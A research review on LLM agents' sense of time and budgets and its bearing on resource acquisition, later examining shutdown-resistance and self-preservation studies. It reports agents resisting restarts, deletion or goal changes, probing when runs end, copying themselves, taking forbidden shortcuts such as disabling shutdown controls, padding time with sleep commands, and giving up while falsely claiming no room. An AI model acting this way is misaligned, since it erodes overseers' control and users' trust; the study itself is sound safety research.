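An agent may also need to know how long ago it learned something. If it found a free machine on a shared cluster two minutes ago, the machine is probably still free, but after six hours the agent should check again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models make this distinction. They wrote conversations in 76 settings, ranging from published regulations to stock markets, with three versions of each that differed only in the time before the user's last question. Human annotators judged whether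 the agent should answer from what it already had or call a tool again.

Without timestamps, the models agreed with the human judgements about as often as random choices would, scoring 50%, as expected when the three versions contained exactly the same text. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. The models still had to subtract one time from another and judge how quickly that kind of fact goes out of date. Extra instructions in the prompt did little for most models, while further training on such cases looked more promising.

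Even when a prompt gives both the deadline and the elapsed time, small models can fail to compare them. Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, asked models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether a team can still meet a 20-minute limit 25 minutes after the alert. Three models answered every question correctly when the wording was conversational, but scored between 38% and 75% when they had to answer yes or no. The test had only eight scenarios, and the yes-or-no version also used stricter rules for reading the answers, which may explain part of the drop.

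### A budget of tool calls

An agent with a limit on actions does not have to convert time into steps, provided it knows how many actions it has left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-research agents separate limits on calls to a search engine and to a tool that opens web pages. The run ended when the agent answered or reached either limit. Some agents also had a Budget Tracker, which added a note after each tool result giving the number of calls used and remaining.

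The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers (%) | Searches per question | Cost per question (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 8.0 |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6 | 14.2 | 9.9 |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

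Without the tracker, raising the allowance from 10 to 30 calls increased the average number of searches by three-quarters, but raising it from 30 to 100 added less than half a search. The limit of 10 cut off many runs. At the higher limits, most agents stopped by themselves because they thought they had found the answer or were stuck, and they had no running count of the calls they had left.

Most of the difference in searching between the first two rows probably comes from when the program stopped the agents. An experimenter who compared only those rows might instead attribute it to the longer horizon. Counting acquisitions over whole runs could lead to the same mistake.

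With the tracker and an allowance of ten calls, the agent was as accurate as it was with an allowance of 100 and no tracker, at about two-thirds of the cost. When the allowance was 100 with and without the tracker, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions. These gains are modest, and some are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

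The gains could have come from the running count or from the advice the agent received. The note also told the agent to make the best use of its resources, and the first message advised it on how to use the tools at different budget levels. An agent that followed this advice could do better without working out what the remaining calls were worth. To isolate the effect of the count, an experimenter would have to give every agent the same advice and vary only the numbers.

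Liu and colleagues also built a larger system called BATS, which plans around the budget more explicitly. It separates clues that could produce candidate answers from clues that can only confirm one, then keeps a branching plan of what it has tried. When it has a candidate answer, it checks the evidence and the remaining calls to decide whether to continue on the same line or try another. BATS reached higher accuracy with fewer calls than the methods it was compared with. But as with the planner in Kang's repeated games, the result may not apply to the model in an ordinary loop.

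Limits on tool calls also require an agent to choose which calls are worth making. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this choice with seven models, a search tool and a calculator. They measured how well each model did on each question with and without the tool to find where a call would help, then compared those questions with the ones on which the model chose to make a call.

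The models often exceeded budgets stated in the prompt and failed to keep track of budgets they had to work out themselves. They also used their calls badly. On questions about people, places and other entities, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time and 0.85 when it could choose. Searching only where it helped would have raised the score to 0.94. Giving the models information about costs had uneven effects and sometimes made their choices worse.

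Given the same questions, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) searched every time and Mistral 3.1 (24 billion) never did. Models like these would probably always accept or always refuse a resource, whatever the horizon, so an experimenter would learn nothing about how far ahead they plan. A pilot study could identify them by offering one resource obviously worth having and one obviously useless.

Wu and colleagues could often predict whether a model needed a tool more accurately from its internal activations than by asking it. Using those predictions to ration tool calls usually improved results. The models therefore contained useful information that they did not use when deciding whether to call a tool. Similarly, Qwen3-4B represented a deadline internally but often chose an investment that could not meet it.

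### Estimating how much work is left

Many assignments end when the work is finished, so an agent has to estimate how much work remains. In the file-conversion example, the second machine takes ten steps to acquire and then doubles the agent's speed. With 30 files left, the agent needs 30 steps without the machine and 25 with it. If it wrongly believes only 15 files are left, it will expect to need 15 steps without the machine and about 18 with it, and will refuse a machine that would have saved five steps.

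In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents estimate what they still need to finish a task. They recorded complete runs without a budget, then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether success within the budget had become impossible. The model had to give a range rather than a single number. Because the questions came after the run, answering them couldn't change the agent's work or use up its budget.

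The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, web research, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. In the first three, the agents estimated what Lin and colleagues call an internal budget, mainly the number of tokens they would generate. The warehouse had external budgets of money, time and storage space, which the agents committed through their decisions.

Success at a task was only weakly related to accuracy in estimating its cost. The correlation was about 0.35, so differences in success would account for only about 12% of the differences in estimation. The correlation is only a rough indication, because the paper applies it to the accuracy of the ranges in one place and to predictions of success in another. In the web-research task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76% against 71%), but its ranges contained the true cost less often (23% against 37%).

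On every task, all five models underestimated their remaining needs more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the run. By then, the agent would have little time to benefit from a resource it should have acquired earlier.

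Stopping an agent when it judged success impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting success from 26% to about 90%, but even after further training, its predicted ranges contained the amount actually needed only 47% of the time. Predicting whether a task can be finished is apparently easier to learn than predicting how much it will take.

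An acquisition experiment can record both kinds of estimate by replaying runs in the same way. If an agent refuses a useful tool, the experimenter can return to that point in the run and ask how many steps the agent expects to need. An estimate below the break-even point would suggest that the agent underestimated the work, although an answer given in a replay may not reflect the reason for the original choice.

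### Countdowns supplied by the developer

Some models receive a budget signal even if the experimenter doesn't add one. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's API automatically gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 the size of their context window (all the text a model can take into account at once, including its reply). After every tool call, these models also receive the number of tokens used and remaining. Opus models from version 4.7 onwards, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable 5 and 5.1 models don't receive this count.

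If an experimenter gave the same prompt to Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, one agent would see a countdown and the other would not. A difference in resource acquisition could then come from the interface rather than the models.

For newer models, developers can set a countdown themselves. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an optional token budget that covers everything the model does in response to one user message, including its reasoning, its tool calls and the results it reads. The model receives a running count of the tokens left, but the limit is advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action. A separate setting enforces a limit on the output of each request.

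This separation lets experimenters vary the stated horizon while keeping the enforced one the same. Developers can also set the remaining amount separately from the total, an option intended for programs that shorten the conversation history during a run. An experimenter could use this option to give agents with identical histories different remaining budgets, much as the *CoopShift* experiment gave models identical histories and different futures.

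Token budgets are harder for the agent to plan with than step budgets. In an example from Anthropic, an agent with 100,000 tokens makes three requests that use 19,000 in total. At that rate, its budget would last about 16 requests. If each request is a step, the five-step tool would be barely worth acquiring at the start, and a small error in the expected tokens per request would reverse the right choice. Acquiring a resource could also use up the budget quickly if it returned a lot of text.

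The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns that the countdown doesn't appear in the data returned to the developer. An experimenter therefore can't save the exact numbers the model received and has to reconstruct them. *Task budgets* also warns that a model with far too small a budget may refuse the task, attempt a much smaller version or stop early. In all three cases it would probably acquire fewer resources, but only because it was doing less work, so an experimenter should check that agents with small budgets still attempt the same task.

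Agents can also stop early because they misjudge how much context they have left. An engineering article by Anthropic describes "context anxiety", in which a model starts wrapping up its work as it approaches its own estimate of its context limit. The behaviour was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that summarising earlier parts of the conversation didn't solve it, and the engineers had to stop the agent and hand its work to a new one with an empty context. The problem had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the workaround to show why assumptions about models need to be rechecked as the models improve.

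fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, gives a second-hand account of a similar experience at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Its engineers reportedly found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave precise but incorrect figures. Part of their remedy was to switch on a version with a window of one million tokens.

These reports are the clearest case so far of an agent's belief about its horizon affecting its work while the real limit was still some way off. They come from engineers fixing a product, who had no control groups and published no rates, and they cover one model from 2025. They also describe how an agent finishes a task, which is a different decision from whether to invest near the start.

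### Working for a set time

A user can also ask an agent to work for a set time, such as an hour. An agent given a deadline may finish early, but one given a set working time is supposed to keep going until the time is up. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measures how closely agents follow such requests. It records how long the agent itself runs, which METR's measure of capability does not.

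The benchmark has 222 tasks from 18 existing collections, including exam questions, software projects, office work and AI research. Every agent attempted each task three times with different requested times, typically each four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Requested times ranged from one minute to 60 hours. Agents were prompted to work for the full period and complete the task as well as they could.

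The agent could keep working past the requested time, until a hidden cutoff at twice the longest time requested for that task. The cutoff was the same for all three attempts, so the experimenters varied the stated horizon while keeping the enforced one fixed. They also removed the tasks' usual time limits, and the agents could check a clock. Each model ran in a harness, a program that supplies the model with tools and runs its loop. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code.

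| Result | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Stopped earlier than that | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Stopped later than that | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical error, as a factor | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Astra's misses were mostly small overruns on the shortest requests. Sol ran over on 91% of the shortest requests but was on time for 64% of the longest. Fable ran over on 79% of the shortest requests, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. It stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after 30% of the requested time. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested.

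The last row of the table compares attempts at the same task. Pooling all the runs would exaggerate Fable's responsiveness. Running time in the pooled data rises about fivefold when the requested time is 16 times longer, but harder tasks came with longer requested times and would have taken longer anyway. An acquisition experiment that compared hour-long assignments with week-long ones would have the same problem.

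The difference between the models wasn't mainly due to their harnesses. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, and Astra still kept far closer to the requested times. Fable tended to think first and count time only from when it first checked the clock. When asked to take 75 seconds on a chemistry question in Codex, it thought for ten minutes, then checked the clock to pace itself and answered after 15 minutes.

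Fable responded much more to the requested time on open-ended tasks, where there was always something left to build or improve. On five such collections, its running time rose about 8.5-fold when the request was 16 times longer, compared with 1.6-fold on the other 13. In one optimisation problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes produced runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. Fable stopped after 30–41% of the requested time, so it missed every target but still adjusted how long it worked to the request.

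### What agents do with extra time

An agent can fill the requested time without making progress. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 49 transcripts from Astra's on-time runs on tasks other than exam questions. In 11, the agent was still changing its result near the end or running a job the task needed. In 24, it was checking earlier work, which may have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. The sample is small, and most of it comes from three of the 18 collections.

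Fable did something similar on an exam question. It had an answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept calling the clock until the time had passed.

More time usually didn't improve the results. On almost two-thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same with its longest request as with its shortest, and it scored higher on about a quarter. Astra worked around 12 times longer but improved on only 23% of tasks. In one exception, a computer-use task, Fable scored 36% with a 15-minute request and 100% with a 60-minute one.

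The break-even formula assumes that the agent earns something at every remaining step, but an agent that has completed its task has nothing left to earn. Suppose a task takes 20 steps without the five-step tool and between 18 and 19 with it, including the time to acquire the tool. If the user has set a working time of 40 steps, the agent gains nothing by finishing slightly sooner, unless it can use the remaining steps to improve the result. A longer working time should therefore increase acquisition only when there is useful work to fill it, as in the open-ended tasks.

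The agents were also worse at predicting their running times than at working for a requested time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them how long each task would take, then measured separate runs with no requested time. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too high, depending on the agent. Astra's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9, although it missed requested times by a factor of only 1.2. An agent only has to compare a clock with a number in the prompt to meet a requested time, but to forecast its running time it has to know how much work the task involves and how quickly it can do it.

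These errors are the opposite of those in *BAGEN*, where agents underestimated how much they still needed. The two studies used different models, tasks and questions, so the choice of minutes or tokens as the unit may not explain the difference. But an agent that overestimates its work in minutes could acquire a tool it doesn't need, while one that underestimates its work in tokens could refuse a tool that would help. An experimenter should therefore ask for an estimate in the same unit as the limit in the prompt.

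The agents estimated the length of a finished run quite accurately when the transcript contained timestamps and other clues. When the experimenters removed those clues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and the other two agents were wrong by a factor of about 2.6. Much of the agents' apparent sense of time therefore depends on times written in the transcript. An experimenter who wants to give an agent a false or vague time horizon would have to remove such clues from log files and tool results as well as from the prompt.

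Agents may also try to find the real limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a September 2026 investigation in which Von Arx and colleagues reported that agents apparently from OpenAI's internal runs had used an external "heartbeat" signal to probe when their runs would end. An agent that does this can estimate the enforced horizon and disregard the one in the prompt.

AgentTime used only one wording of the request. Each agent attempted each task only once per requested time, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single tasks. AgentTime also ran all three agents at maximum reasoning effort, which may help explain why they so often exceeded the shortest requested times.

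### Stopping on time and investing early

Agents respond most reliably when the limit is in turns or when they can see how much remains. They respond much less to a clock deadline stated only at the start, and their response to a requested working time depends heavily on the model. These responses don't show that agents plan around the limit. If two agents each have 40 steps and stop exactly on time, but only one starts by acquiring the five-step tool, that agent earns more. Their stopping times would not show this difference in how they used their first five steps.

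A simple rule such as "finish when little time is left" could explain much of the behaviour in these studies. It could lead a negotiator to accept an offer as the countdown runs out, or a coding agent to wrap up when it believes its context is nearly full. But an agent can't use this rule to decide at the start of a run whether a tool is worth acquiring, because that requires comparing the whole remaining run with what the agent must give up to get the tool.

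The warehouse in *BAGEN* comes closest to requiring this kind of comparison. Its agents bought stock and could take out loans, which helped in the short term but had to be repaid. Lin and colleagues kept the period at 24 weeks and scored the agents' estimates rather than their purchases. Varying the number of weeks while keeping the opening stock and prices the same would show whether the agents invest less when they have less time to benefit.

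## Telling a model that it will soon be shut down or that this is its last round

In theory, an agent that learns it will be shut down in 12 steps should refuse the five-step tool, which yields a net gain only when more than 15 steps remain. But the same news can give the agent a reason to gather other resources that would keep it running. An experiment that counts all resources together could therefore show a fall, a rise or no change in acquisition.

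### Two opposite predictions

Suppose the agent earns 1 unit per step and has 12 steps left. It could spend five of them acquiring a resource that gives it a probability p of running for 40 further steps. It would then earn 7 units before the announced end and expect 40p afterwards, compared with 12 units if it kept working. The resource is worth acquiring when p is above one in eight. With 20 steps left, the agent gives up the same five units, so the threshold is the same. A nearer shutdown makes the tool not worth acquiring but doesn't change the value of this second resource, provided the agent still has five steps to get it. If no shutdown were coming, the second resource would be useless.

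The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that staying in operation would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. Elliott Thornley later proved a more precise version. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. If the agent's preferences meet six conditions, it prevents shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and causes shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it is shut down.

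Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that both arguments need further assumptions to show that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so it may accept shutdown even if staying on would help with one of them. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it interfered with the button. An agent trained to accept shutdown might not meet that condition. In the example, it would attach a penalty to interfering, and would interfere only if 40p exceeded five plus that penalty.

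A rise in acquisition near the end isn't enough to confirm the second prediction. *Theory of Scene* (2026) points out that emptying a shared pool can be the best final move when the last round is known. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) found a jump in extraction in the last period. An experimenter also can't separate the two predictions when running out of a resource ends the run, as in the budget model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues or the simulated world of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), where agents without energy die. A clearer test would offer a tool that only speeds up the work, and would separately record any attempt to stay running.

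### What ends, and who carries on

Researchers often treat different endings as one event. For example, a test of shutdown resistance in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) groups being shut down, deleted, replaced, paused and retired. These events differ in whether a resource can still be useful afterwards.

| Event | What stops | Does anyone still pursue the goal? | Can the tool still pay off afterwards? |
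|---|---|---|---|
| End of an episode | This run, while the model keeps running elsewhere | Only if a person or another run continues the task | Only if they inherit the tool |
| Pause | This run, for a while | Yes, the same agent after the pause | Yes, if the tool is still there and enough steps remain |
| Replacement | This agent | Yes, if the successor has the same goal | Yes, if the successor inherits the tool |
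| Permanent deletion | Every copy of the model's parameters | Only if another system has the same goal | Only if that system inherits the tool |

Neither prediction holds if an equally good system with the same goal will replace the agent. If the successor inherits the tool, the relevant horizon is the successor's, so the agent should acquire the tool even if it will have only one step left afterwards. Staying on also wouldn't help the agent achieve its goal.

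Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, turns this into a definition. Take two situations, s and s′, that differ only in whether the agent is running. If U is the value the agent places on a situation and G is how well its goal is achieved there, the agent is indifferent to its own existence when

$$U(s) - U(s') = G(s) - G(s')$$

If the successor is equally good, the right-hand side is zero, so an agent that still tried to stay on would be placing some value on its own continuation. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by giving a model the same performance data in two roles, first as the system in use and then as the candidate to replace that system. The model shows the bias if it judges the improvement too small when it would be replaced but large enough when it would take over.

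All this assumes the agent has a settled view of what counts as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked open models to approve or decline changes to their own deployment, after telling them that the alternatives met the team's requirements equally well. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which each of four models without special training refused the change. It omits OpenAI's gpt-oss, which usually declined to answer.

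| Proposed change | Muse | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the running process and start a new one | 40 | 6 | 0 | 100 |
| Install new parameters and delete every old copy | 47 | 64 | 62 | 38 |
| Delete the rest of the model series and stop its development | 55 | 36 | 92 | 8 |
| Give the model a different objective | 97 | 31 | 55 | 72 |

Of the four models, only Muse refused a new objective more often than the other changes in the table, and it refused a new set of preferences, which isn't in the table, slightly more often (100%). If the models refused changes mainly to preserve their current goal, all four should have refused a new objective most often. Gemma refused every restart, although a restart leaves the objective and the parameters unchanged. An experimenter therefore can't assume that two models will interpret "you will be shut down" the same way.

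Hao and Ho then trained the models on 1,200 short dialogues that specified what "I" refers to and expressed no preferences. Models trained to identify with their goal approved 95% of proposals to shut them down, delete their parameters and hand their work to an identical system, but only 52% when the replacement was unrelated and had a different goal. Models trained to identify with their running process approved 11% of proposals with the identical replacement and 5% with the unrelated one. The identical system also shared the model's parameters and memories, so preserving the goal may not explain the whole difference. The models were answering hypothetical questions and had no opportunity to act on their answers.

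### A points game with a last round

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, combined threats to the model with a final-round instruction. Models were told to maximise points in a game where picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty: less GPU computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, a period of shutdown, or a chance that the model's weights would be deleted. In a sixth, picking 2 earned the model free time. The prompt rated the penalty or benefit from 0 (none) to 10, which for deletion meant certainty. The model replied with a single digit, 50 times at each level.

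For each penalty, Mikaelson and colleagues fitted a curve to the choices. Its slope measures how sharply the model's choice of 3 declines as the penalty rises, and its switching point is the penalty level at which the model picks 3 half the time. They tested eight models on the six versions, giving 48 combinations. Five combinations showed a clear and consistent trade-off, and 26 showed none.

Some reactions had little to do with the shutdown level. The fitted curve for GPT-4o puts its chance of picking 3 at only about 10% at a shutdown level of 0, where there was no shutdown to avoid. The mention of shutdown alone may have deterred it.

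A model might also avoid these penalties only because they would reduce its points in later rounds. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues added "This is the FINAL round of the game" and reran the six of the eight models that were still available. If later points were the reason, the models should have picked 3 more often, which would raise their switching points. The table gives the switching points without and with the added sentence. "Took 3" and "refused 3" mean that a model mostly took or mostly refused 3 at every level.

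| Model | Less GPU capacity | Human oversight | Period of shutdown | Chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3 → 2.3 | 7.3 → 3.8 | refused 3 → refused 3 | 3.9 → 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | took 3 → took 3 | took 3 → took 3 | took 3 → took 3 | 4.1 → 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 → 7.7 | 8.5 → 8.6 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 1.1 → 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 3.8 → 1.4 | 3.0 → 0.9 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

GPT-4o's aversions to losing GPU capacity and to oversight both weakened when measured by the slope (from −1.79 to −1.08 for GPU capacity and from −0.57 to −0.37 for oversight). The switching point didn't move for GPU capacity, but it showed a stronger aversion to oversight. Mikaelson and colleagues call it paradoxical that the aversion to losing GPU capacity weakened while the aversion to oversight grew, but they judged GPU capacity by the slope and oversight by the switching point.

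Mikaelson and colleagues found partial support for the later-points explanation in GPT-5, whose response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant in the final round. The slope barely changed, from −0.20 to −0.16, but the sample fell from 50 answers per level to 10, which makes the uncertainty about 2.2 times larger. With the smaller sample, even an unchanged slope of −0.20 would have a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The prompt for capability restrictions also described its scale in terms of shutdown time, apparently by mistake. GPT-5's switching point for deletion moved in the predicted direction too, although Mikaelson and colleagues count deletion as evidence against the explanation because the response remained significant.

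Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 less often in the final round, the opposite of the prediction. Its final-round results for GPU capacity and oversight are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error, so the apparent change for oversight is unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 responded clearly only to the risk of deletion, and in both versions it gave up the extra point at almost any level of that risk.

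### What the final-round result can show

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that Gemini's choices reflect stable values rather than planning for future reward. Comparing its choices with and without the added sentence is weak evidence for this, because the original prompt contained a single question, with no history and no mention of later rounds. If Gemini already treated that question as the only round, the added sentence gave it no new information, and its choices should have stayed the same whether or not it was planning for future points.

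The refusals in the final round are more informative. A model that was only maximizing its points in this game and treated the round as the last would pick 3 regardless of the consequences. Gemini and Sonnet often didn't, so game points alone can't explain their choices.

A model could still be planning for something beyond the game. If its goal is to help users, it would lose every later chance to do so if someone deleted its weights, even after the points game ended. Mikaelson and colleagues defined their hypothesis to cover only points within the game, so its failure is weak evidence about longer-range goals. Deletion is a poor penalty for this kind of test, because the experimenter can't confine its consequences to the rounds in the prompt.

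A penalty that applies only within the game would work better. Suppose picking 3 reduces the model's earnings by 1 point in each later round. Picking 2 loses 1 point now, so it is better only if more than one round remains after the current one. The experimenter could state that zero, one, two or ten rounds remain, collect the same number of samples for each, and check whether the model switches to 2 when two or more remain. This would still measure what a model gives up to keep a resource, which may differ from what it would give up to acquire one.

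### Shutdown described as permanent

The points game included both a temporary shutdown and a permanent deletion. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 mostly accepted even the longest shutdown but gave up points to avoid deletion. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to giving up points at a slightly lower level for shutdown than for deletion. The levels aren't comparable, though, because the shutdown levels were lengths of time and the deletion levels were probabilities.

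Other evidence suggests that the stated reason for a shutdown can matter as much as its permanence. Thorstad reports that Google DeepMind researchers tested three leading models that had resisted an interruption to their work. The models stopped resisting when the researchers explained that they would be permanently erased and replaced by a more capable system. If permanence alone drove resistance, the models should have resisted more. But the researchers also told them why they were being shut down and that they would have a successor, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of permanence.

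In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) asked working agents to stop, giving various reasons, and let them check whether each request was genuine. Agents complied in most responses. They were least likely to carry on when told that the team had cancelled the task, which fits the idea that agents continue partly because their work is unfinished. A few agents read a request to stop as a deadline and hurried to finish, so for them it acted as a very short time horizon.

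Some experiments make termination depend on the agent's performance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, measured resource use directly by counting the copies of itself that an agent created beyond what its task required. They first told agents not to use the computing cluster's resources, then added that an agent that failed its task would be shut down and replaced. Excess copying became more common in one of four models but not the other three, with only ten runs per condition. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, found misconduct by agents that faced dismissal if their company kept losing money. In both experiments the agent could avoid termination by reporting success, so the threat penalized failure without changing the time available.

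To isolate the effect of permanence, an experimenter would have to vary only whether the agent could later be restarted, keeping the reason for the shutdown, its timing and the successor the same. Testing the effect of the time horizon would require a shutdown at a fixed step, regardless of how well the agent performed.

### When agents expect to end

A shutdown notice can shorten an agent's planning only if the agent believes it. Agents may also expect an end that nobody has announced, as in the "context anxiety" that Anthropic's engineers described. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied it with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 4,095 for 12 disks. All the puzzles fitted within the models' token limits, yet models sometimes gave up, claiming they lacked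 room to finish.

| Model | Failures in which the model gave up for this reason (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42 |
| o4-mini | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 |

When models expressed this worry, they overestimated the tokens required by about 24%, whereas they otherwise underestimated them by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that the overestimates lead models to give up. However, they asked for the estimates only after each attempt, so a model could have been justifying a decision it had already made. Training on successful solutions that contained no such worry cut the behaviour by more than half.

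Behaviour that suggests a model believes its horizon is short can have another explanation. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) let agents decide when to compact their context, which means replacing earlier text with a summary to free up space. When Kimi was instructed to consider compacting only at 85% of the context limit, its median first compaction came at about 84%. Without the instruction, it came at 29%. Claude Opus almost never compacted with the instruction, but did so at a median of 16% without it. The early compaction could reflect an expectation of running out of room, but many models have been trained to keep their context short, and a habit learned from that training would look the same.

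Agents may also look for evidence about the real limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a 2026 report of agents probing when their runs would end. An agent told that it has 12 steps left could still acquire the five-step tool because it has found such evidence and expects 40. An experimenter who knew only the stated horizon might mistake this for an attempt to survive or a failure to plan. Replaying the run, as in *BAGEN*, and asking the agent how many steps it expects to have left would help distinguish these explanations.

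## Resource-acquisition experiments and the horizons they have used

Few resource-acquisition experiments were designed to study time. They test whether an agent will break a rule to get money or computing power, how much it takes from a stock that regrows, or how well it invests a company's cash. But each one gives the agent some amount of time, and the experiment can test the theory only if that time is long enough for the agent to benefit from acquiring a resource.

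*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents office tasks with an unauthorised shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) had models harvest potatoes from a stock that regrows. *Theory of Scene* used GovSim, an older simulation in which several agents share a resource such as a fishery. In two benchmarks the agent ran a startup, for a simulated year in *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) and for 500 simulated days in *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026). *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents that had been making money for another purpose would stop once they had enough.

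| Experiment | Time the agent had | Did it know the end? | Could the resource pay off in time? | Did the experimenters vary the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues: office shortcuts | One short task | Some tasks had a deadline or a coming shutdown | Yes, usually at once | No |
| Pihlakas and Kuriakose: potato harvest | 100 steps | No | Yes, within about four steps | No |
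| *Theory of Scene*: shared resource | 12 or 120 rounds | Yes | Yes, the stock regrows each round | Yes, but the long test reports only survival and total gain |
| He and colleagues: startup | One simulated year | The system prompt gave no end date | Yes, a client's trust can halve later work | No |
| Chen and colleagues: startup | 500 or 50 simulated days | Yes | Yes in the best 500-day runs, but no model made a profit in 50 days | Yes, but the 50-day results show only cash |
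| Arike and colleagues: stock trading | 2 to 64 steps of making money, then 10 more | It knew what would end the first phase, but not when | The agent no longer needed profits when scoring began | Only the first phase |

### Shortcuts in office tasks

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues wrote seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually breaks the rules. Three of the shortcuts involve resources: taking another team's cloud credits, using a privileged account for a GPU job, and moving money into a restricted reserve so that an audit passes. The other four keep something running or preserve information, for instance by disabling the controls about to shut down a machine. A program checks the files and services to determine whether the agent finished the task and, separately, whether it took the shortcut.

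Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 168 runs per model. They took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The rate was 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% for Kimi K2.6 and at most 4.2% for the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Of the 86 cases, 42 were in the three resource tasks, including 37 in the cloud-credit task.

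The versions differ in whether someone is watching, how clear the rule is, how much is at stake, whether the rules allow the shortcut, whether the shortcut helps with the task, and whether the official procedure works. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, increasing shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 points less often if it didn't help with the task. This suggests they took it partly because it was useful, as the theory of acquisition assumes.

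None of the versions changes how much time the agent has. The closest is the one that *Instrumental Choices* calls existential framing and its project page calls "no carry-over." Presumably it tells the agent that nothing will carry over to a later session, which would remove any value a resource had after the task. The rate was 0.5 percentage points lower than in the otherwise similar high-stakes version, a difference of one run in 210. There was little value to remove, because most of the shortcuts helped only with the current task. The exception was a task in which the agent could hide notes for its future sessions, and the models did that in only 2 of 240 runs.

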